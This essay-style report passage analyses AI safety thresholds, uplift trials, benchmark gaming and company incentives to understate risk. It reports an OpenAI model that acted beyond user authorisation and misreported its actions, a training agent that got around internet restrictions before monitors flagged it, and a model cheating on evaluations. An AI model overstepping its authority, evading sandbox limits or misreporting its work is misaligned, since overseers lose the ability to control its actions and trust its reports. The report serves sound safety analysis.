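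### How could the forecast turn out wrong?

Anthropic's progress over the next year could fall short of double the baseline. It could reach double because of new staff or ideas, with AI playing a small part. Or it could reach double once and then level off. Any of these outcomes would count against the determination under the policy's conditions.

Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't specify the future models, the expected acceleration or a date. If progress in 2027 is ordinary, Anthropic can therefore reply that the models it had in mind have not arrived. METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not share, so some numbers evidently exist.

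Anthropic could make the forecast testable by giving, for example, a 70% chance that its capability index will rise at least twice as fast as a stated baseline between November 2026 and November 2027. It would have to commit to one version of the index, because changing the assumptions moved METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. The index would also need to have enough difficult tasks left, which may be a problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

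If Anthropic keeps delaying training for safety, it may never reach a doubled pace, and the forecast would look wrong because the company acted on it. Anthropic should therefore forecast what will happen if it does not slow down, and say how much it has slowed down. The obvious place for both would be the report on the company's pace and where it stood against its policy, which McCandlish promised on 5 November would follow within weeks.

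### Was it right to decide this way?

The best reason to use a forecast is that measurements reveal acceleration late. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 14 points a year, which is Epoch's estimate for the frontier, and the pace doubles to 28. Scores then pull ahead of the old trend by a little over a point a month. If the scores are so noisy that only a six-point gap is convincing, a company needs about five months to recognise the change. In that time it makes as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the old pace, possibly with models that nobody has studied properly. This delay is a practical concern, because Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

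Acting early also had fairly little downside here, because better security and closer monitoring of AI agents would be useful even if research never doubled in speed. In the January example of network break-ins, being unprepared was nine times as harmful as preparing unnecessarily, so safeguards had to be ready at a 10% chance. By that standard, Anthropic decided late. People normally "expect" something when they think it more likely than not, and METR found it plausible that the crossing came in mid-July, almost four months before the determination. A lower bar, such as a 10% or 20% chance of a doubling, would have suited a threshold meant to get safeguards ready.

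However, a rule based on expectations gives a company a lot of discretion. Anthropic could have looked at the same data, expected slightly less than a doubling, and waited to declare the threshold met, and nobody outside the company could have shown that its forecast was wrong. A measured threshold at least lets an evaluator with access recalculate the result, as METR did when it arrived at 1.97. Anthropic made the more cautious choice and declared the threshold met.

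Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast also makes the word "met" less informative. If the doubling shows up in Anthropic's data next spring, the company will have no further threshold of this kind to announce, even though an observed doubling would be much stronger evidence than an expected one. Anthropic could fix this by declaring the two separately, with different measures for each. An expected doubling would require it to finish its monitoring and security work, and an observed one could trigger longer waiting periods before new models join the research.

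## How do estimates of hazard become pass marks for release?

Anthropic uses its AI research threshold to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. A company about to release a model has to decide something more specific, whether the harm it expects from that model is small enough to accept. To decide this by numbers, it needs an estimate of the harm and a limit to compare it with. Both are hard to produce, so most companies set their limits on something easier to measure, such as a test score.

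### From a threat to a number

A harm estimate starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse a model and how. Suppose people with little scientific training try to make a biological weapon. Let N be the number of attempts a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and H the number of deaths if it does. The expected number of deaths a year is then N × p × H. If the model multiplies the chance of success by *u*, its uplift, it adds

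N × p × H × (*u* − 1)

deaths a year. With ten attempts, a 1% chance of success and 1,000 deaths per success (all invented), the baseline is 100 deaths a year. A model with an uplift of 1.2 adds 20.

Testing the model can help estimate *u* but helps little with the other inputs. The same model adds 2 deaths if there is only one attempt a year and 200 if there are a hundred. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that nobody has all the information needed for such an estimate. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attempt an attack.

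An average can also hide the worst outcomes. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people gives the same 100 expected deaths a year, but many people would consider it worse. Regulators in other industries set separate limits for accidents of different sizes more often than they set a single limit on the average.

Koessler and colleagues also advise stating the added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a pass mark of "no more than 50% above the baseline" permits 50 extra deaths when the baseline is 100 but only one when the baseline is 2.

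### How much risk is too much?

Other industries already set exact values for risk thresholds, which cap the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits, and operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

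AI companies can't simply borrow one of these numbers, because they vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a likelihood of 1 in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

The total risk a threshold allows also depends on whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. US regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, such as falling debris, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If an AI company applied its limit for total risk separately to biology, hacking and loss of control, it could accept three times the risk it intended.

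Companies also use different baselines. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows that OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. If the baseline keeps moving, a large total increase can go unnoticed. For example, if each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 20% over what was already available, none of them exceeds a 50% limit, but after three models the chance is 73% higher than at the start.

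Risk estimates are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would work out which abilities would push the risk over its limit without added safeguards. In the invented example, a limit of 50 added deaths a year corresponds to an uplift of 1.5, so the capability threshold would be the ability to make a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

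Published capability thresholds are much less precise. A model crosses them if it gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what these words mean. A pass mark on a test is precise, but test scores are a less direct measure of the harm.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | At most 50 added deaths a year (invented) | Nothing in principle, but every factor needs an estimate |
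| Capability threshold | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat | How many people would try, and how many they would kill |
| Test-score pass mark | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | All of that, and whether the answers help anyone succeed |

METR's template for less advanced developers, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, uses benchmark scores as pass marks. It calls them "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and therefore sets them conservatively.

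### A trial with 153 novices

A company can measure uplift directly by giving some people the model and comparing them with people who don't have it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

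The researchers had planned to judge the trial by how many people finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. This null result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

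Other results leaned towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In a post-hoc analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a "typical" task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. Post-hoc results deserve less trust than those from a planned analysis, although other statistical models gave broadly similar estimates.

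The trial also tested a forecast from a companion study, in which subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, an uplift of 2.25. Both groups did much worse than predicted. A company that had relied on this forecast would have expected the models to more than double the harm. The trial makes an uplift that large look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since 2.25 is inside the interval.

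The Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have an interest in the result, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. To limit bias, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

### Would these models pass at 50%?

Suppose a company will release a model only if it raises harm by no more than 50% above the baseline, and assume that harm rises in proportion to a novice's chance of success. The pooled estimate is then a 42% increase in harm, with a range from a 26% decrease to a 162% increase. The models would pass at the central estimate but fail at the upper end of the range.

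AI could make novices less successful, as the lower end of the range implies. The models in the trial often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and beginners have trouble spotting such errors.

If the uncertainty about the uplift is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true uplift is above 50%. A company with a 50% limit that released these models because the estimate was 42% would be taking that chance of exceeding its limit. To be 90% sure of staying within the limit, it would have to raise the limit to about 110% or get better evidence.

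A pass mark therefore has to state both the limit and how sure the company must be that a model is within it. In this case, the required certainty matters more than the exact limit, because if the company doubled the limit from 50% to 100%, the models would still pass at the central estimate and fail at the upper end.

Adding participants to the trial would narrow the interval only slowly. To lower the upper end from 2.62 to 1.5 without changing the central estimate, the interval would have to shrink to about one-eleventh of its width on a logarithmic scale. That normally takes about 125 times as many participants, or 19,000 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. Even that might not be enough, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. It would be more practical to choose tasks that more novices can finish, or to base the pass mark on how many steps people complete.

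### Does harm rise in step with success?

The assumption that harm is proportional to success in the laboratory is doubtful. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. If AI also made that preparation 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the combined uplift for preparation and laboratory work would be about 2. Five independent stages with the same uplift would give a combined uplift of almost 6. But the pooled analysis estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks, which is less than for a typical single task, so there is no sign in the trial that the benefits multiply.

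AI could also change the number of attempts. No trial with recruited participants can measure that, although participants with AI in this trial were more likely to start the tasks. If a model doubled the number of people who attempted an attack without making any of them more competent, their uplift would be 1 but the harm would still double. The number of deaths per successful attack could change too, particularly if a trained biologist used the model to design something worse. This trial couldn't test that because it included only novices.

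Most of the participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker would probably try harder. The models are also more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Given these problems, the 42% alone can't justify a release, but benchmark scores would be a worse basis. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

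### xAI's pass marks

xAI chose test scores for its pass marks. Its limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions says nothing about deaths or even uplift, but the trial's figures allow a rough calculation of what it might permit.

Suppose a model that answered every question would have an uplift of 2.62, the upper end of the trial's interval. If answering 1 question in 20 gave an attacker a twentieth of that benefit, the model would add about 8% to the baseline harm, well within a 50% limit. But an attacker can rephrase a question after a refusal. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 tries would produce an answer 64% of the time, and the added harm would be about 104%. Real tries aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so the added harm is likely to be between 8% and 104%. A model with this test score could therefore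 either meet the 50% limit or exceed it.

The same limit also permits more risk as models improve. A weak model that answers 4% of restricted questions may reveal little of use, but a model with expert knowledge could reveal a crucial step at the same rate. To hold the risk constant, a company would have to lower the permitted rate for each more capable model or give the most dangerous questions more weight.

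In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI also set a pass mark for dishonesty. A model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. This rate is hard to connect to any amount of harm, because the harm depends on what the model lies about and whether anyone acts on it. Such a lenient limit might catch a badly trained model but would do little to separate a good one from a mediocre one.

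Still, fixed limits like these have an advantage. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test, and xAI can't relax a published limit without leaving a record of the change.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also measures its models' honesty, and the results helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised and did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than the previous model on evaluations of both (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

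Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning that it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are restrictions that it should respect.

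A capability threshold would not have caught these problems, because it tests what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI could still set a pass mark for them by estimating harm, starting from the number of tasks instead of the number of attackers. Suppose users give the model a million tasks a day, it oversteps its authority in 1% of them, and 1 in 10,000 of those oversteps causes serious damage. The result would be one serious incident a day. If OpenAI would accept only one a month, the model could overstep in no more than about 1 task in 3,000. To be 95% confident that the model met this standard, OpenAI would need about 9,000 realistic test tasks without a single overstep. If usage doubled, OpenAI would have to halve the permitted rate.

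Jain's reported comments don't include a score or a limit, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's bar resembles this one. The comparison with the previous model suggests the bar may be partly relative. A rule that each model must be at least as well behaved as the last would stop standards from slipping, but it would also allow whatever risk the last model posed. Total risk could still grow as more people used the models for more important work.

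Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI may have fixed the problems, lowered the pass mark or changed the tests. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra overstepped their authority and misreported their actions on the same tasks.

Whatever the bar was, it affected a real decision. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and announced this the day before its developer conference, when it had strong commercial reasons to show a new model. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform such decisions but not determine them while the estimates are so poor. A company could follow this advice and still publish its test results.

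### What OpenAI has said about its standards

Much of what OpenAI has published describes how it makes decisions. For models at the High level, the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, which leaves as much to judgement as "significant" does in the biology thresholds.

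OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, including test results, monitoring and security, but it cannot succeed or fail until someone decides how much risk is acceptable.

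On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies the idea to training as well as release. In it, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

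OpenAI had already made one such decision a month before the guidelines came out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August until it had "more evidence of alignment", then restarted it on 28 August. "More evidence" is a weak condition, since almost any new favourable result would meet it.

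OpenAI has been more specific about how fast it should respond to warnings. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert met the 30-minute target, but the pause seems to have come about two hours late. Outsiders can work this out only because OpenAI published its time limits. Jain's comments on GPT-6.1 Astra contain no comparable figure.

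## Do capability targets inflate test results?

Research goals, public rankings and productivity targets reward high scores, unlike pass marks such as xAI's. A company that needs a high score can improve its model or raise the score without changing the model's ability.

### Four routes to a higher score

A developer can test many versions of a model and report only the best result. Part of the best version's lead is luck, so this is an example of regressional Goodhart, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects it with the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value usually turns out worse than estimated.

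A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test. This is causal Goodhart, and it can become extremal Goodhart if the training pushes scores beyond the range where they track ability.

A third way to inflate results is to change the tasks or the scoring. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and its developer inspects the 40 failures and discards ten tasks as faulty. The score rises from 60% to 67%. Even if all ten were faulty, the correction could only raise the score, because nobody checked the 60 successes for faults. Scoring rules can affect the result even more, as METR found when deciding how to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that defines its own goal, as OpenAI did for its research intern, can similarly choose what counts as reaching it.

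Finally, people can shift their effort towards whatever the target measures. Programmers whose employer measures how much code they write may spend less time checking their colleagues' code. This is also causal Goodhart, since writing more code doesn't necessarily make software more useful.

Any of these routes becomes adversarial Goodhart when someone uses it to mislead. In French-colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. To correct a score, a tester can estimate the effect of luck and subtract it, but usually needs a new test to measure how much drilling or deliberate gaming has added.

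### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, and one of them ranked second on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the site's scores now influenced billions of dollars of investment, so Meta had good reason to want a high rank.

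The public could not use the model that earned this rank. Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, a Dutch news report, says that Meta entered an experimental version that LMArena described as designed to give answers people prefer. Meta acknowledged that this was a separate version, as already noted in small print beside the result. LMArena had no explicit rule against the practice.

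Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta denied. Nine months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Reporting the best version of a model for each test can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose a company has three versions of a model, and each scores 80% on a different one of three tests and 60% on the other two. Each version averages 67%, but the company can report 80% on all three tests, even though no single version it could release gets those scores.

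LeCun's statement supports the charge of selective reporting but not that of training on test questions. He was also not close to the work. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving the company on poor terms. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, writes that Meta fine-tuned specific models to do well on prominent benchmarks and released different ones. Meta's own admission confirms this only for LMArena.

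### The best of 27

Meta tested many model versions on LMArena but published only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, and found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in them. A developer could see how all its variants did and publish only the best score.

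To see how much luck this adds, suppose the variants are all equally good and each measured score is the true level plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Any one variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above the true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does is about 46%, and the best score is on average 2σ too high.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score | If σ is 11 points |
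|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points |

The 11 points come from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual.

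LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same observation, that the two margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer with 27 variants can exploit that noise by selecting the best scorer. LMArena itself estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and an excess of about 10 points for the best of 27.

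Luck alone could therefore plausibly account for about 10 to 22 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the other model, a difference few users would notice. A lead that size can still move a model up several places where scores are close.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. They give the gain as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It also argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

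Real differences and luck can both raise the top score. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11. The top scorer of 27 variants would then score about 37 points above the average variant, with about 24 points coming from real differences and 13 from luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, so real differences of this size are believable. But "real" here means only that LMArena's voters would continue to prefer the model.

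The calculation also assumes normally distributed noise, which leaves out the long-tailed gaps that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about. If one of 27 variants has learned a style that voters strongly prefer without giving better answers, a developer who picks the highest score will probably pick that variant.

New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the part that came from an appealing style. LMArena said it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. If the score still included 2,000 votes from before release, half of the inflation from luck would remain when LMArena removed the label. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would get no label, yet it would have over three-quarters of the advantage it would get from testing 27. Singh and colleagues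 proposed limiting how many variants a developer can test at a time, such as to three, and publishing every score.

New votes also don't help if a developer enters one model and releases another, as Meta did. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 listing.

The evidence that selection raises scores is strong, because the effect follows from noise in the scores, which both sides acknowledge. Its effect on Llama 4's rank is unknown, since Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

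### Training on last month's questions

Private testing also gives a developer a large supply of test questions. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of LMArena's questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some questions are also repeated. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data help, they trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, using the same number of training steps but different shares of LMArena data. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, where an AI judge compared the models' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether the improvement was general.

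| Share of LMArena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score slipped slightly. If the gain carried over to LMArena, it would be worth about 200 points, roughly ten times what luck alone would add among 27 equal variants. LMArena disputes that the gain would carry over, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and LMArena's human rankings, but that correlation describes how the two tests rank models in general and might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question.

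This is the best causal evidence that training near a test raises the score, because the researchers changed only the training data. But it rests on only one model per mixture. Some of the gain may also be real, since training on questions that people ask could make a model more helpful in ways that MMLU doesn't measure. A better check would be to test the models on new everyday questions from people who have never used LMArena.

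### A mandate to double pull requests

The experiments show how developers can change a score, but not how people respond when their employer sets a target. There is evidence on this from an unnamed mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

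*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

Requests got larger, although the simplest way to game this target would be to split the same work into smaller ones. The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output changed little when the mandate began. It rose mainly after individual developers started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

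He and colleagues take these results as evidence against gaming, and the results make crude splitting unlikely. But they can't show that the additional code is useful, since requests may be bigger only because AI tools write longer programs. Bug fixes also count towards the target, so hasty code can raise the count by introducing bugs that later get fixed. The researchers found no sign of this in the requests that followed AI-written ones, but they could not see whether a later fix touched the same files.

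The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, though this means the share of requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%.

The company's reviewers could not keep up with the number of requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the output figures, this means a typical developer had about eight requests a month with such a comment before the mandate and about nine in April 2026, while requests without one rose from about 13 to 35. Much of the gap was filled by automated review, which rose from 19% of requests to 84%.

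This looks like the fourth route, a shift of effort towards what the target counts. The target counted merged requests but not how carefully anyone had read them, so nobody had to cheat to meet it. Stable revert rates are also less reassuring when fewer people examine the code, because some defects may not be found until after the study ends.

The study is better evidence about AI tools than about targets. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods gave smaller estimates of the average gain from adoption, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

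The comparison would miss gaming by all engineers, because if they had all responded to the mandate by splitting their work in the same way, the increase would have cancelled out. Any such effect would be part of the difference between 2.09 and 1.46, a factor of about 1.4, along with the effects of everything else that changed across the company. To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would need similar companies that adopted the same tools without a target.

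### More code, slightly more software

Developers can also write more code without producing more software when nobody is gaming a target. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied commits, or saved changes to a program, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

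MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. If releases rose in the same proportion to pull requests at He and colleagues' company, doubling pull requests would lead to only about 17% more releases. The company could meet its target honestly and still get a smaller increase in releases than it wanted.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, giving AI effort A and human effort H equal weight, is

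output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. The example assumes equal weights for A and H, but it shows why meeting a target for coding activity can be easy and achieve little. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

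The researchers matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and followed both groups over time. This is reasonably good evidence that the tools increase coding, but it is weaker than a randomised trial because people may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project. That would exaggerate the rise in commits. It could also exaggerate the gap between commits and releases, since a new project produces commits immediately but a release only months later.

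## Do safety thresholds push companies to understate risk?

When crossing a safety threshold means a pause or expensive safeguards, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it benefit from finding that it hasn't. They usually work for the company, often alongside colleagues whose projects would stop.

A simple calculation shows how large the incentive can be. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the company's loss from declaring a crossing, and H the harm if the model has crossed and the company carries on as before. The company bears only a share s of that harm, because most falls on other people. If it counts only its own losses, it will declare a crossing when p × s × H exceeds C, or when p is above C/(sH).

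Suppose that declaring a crossing costs the company $2 billion (C), that an undeclared crossing would cause $40 billion of harm (H), and that the company would bear 10% of that harm (s). These figures are invented. The company will then declare a crossing only when it is more than 50% likely. If the company bore all the harm, it would declare at 5%. If it still bore only 10% of the harm but declaring cost $400 million, it would declare at 10%.

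This incentive can lead a company to understate risk even if nobody lies. Suppose a model could score 60 on a test of hacking skill, and the threshold is 50. Staff choose the prompts, the tools, which tasks count and how to score doubtful answers, and each of these four choices lowers the score by 10%. The reported score is then 39. A reviewer who checked the choices one at a time might find each of them defensible.

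### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky gave a first-hand account of this pressure in February 2026, on the day Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the company's policy. He then argued for the rewrite for about a year and led the work on it. The views in his account were his own.

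The old policy required stronger safeguards once Anthropic's models reached its next thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research. Staff generally took these safeguards to include protecting the models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without either pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

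Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was well placed to notice such pressure, and admitting it does not flatter his employer. But the admission also helped his case for rewriting the policy, since a policy that distorts people's judgement should probably be replaced. Outsiders can't check his view that the calls were reasonable, and the four choices in the example show how reasonable calls can still add up to a wrong answer. Anthropic erred in its own favour when it counted the missing survey answer as a "no", but one small error is weak evidence of a pattern.

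The pressure to understate risk can have the most effect when the evidence is unclear, because staff can then defend either a high or a low estimate and their preferences are more likely to decide between them. Karnofsky thinks companies will be in this position for a long time. Anthropic activated safeguards for its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone in this situation would look alarmist and would mostly help its rivals.

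He expected honest risk reports to become easier to write once a finding of danger no longer obliged Anthropic to pause. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 still understated how much its research had sped up, six months after that obligation ended. In November, Anthropic declared that the AI research threshold had been met, which fits his argument because the declaration would probably have cost the company much more under the old policy. However, the share sale gave Anthropic a separate reason to disclose the risk.

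### What the ASL-3 safeguards achieved

The policy that created this pressure also led to safety work. Part of the ASL-3 safeguards deals with jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get help that a model is supposed to refuse. Anthropic was mainly worried about novices who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

In October 2024, seven months before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic published non-binding plans for four layers of defence. It would control access, use classifiers (smaller AI models) to check requests and answers in real time, use other classifiers to look for threats afterwards, and respond rapidly to newly discovered jailbreaks.

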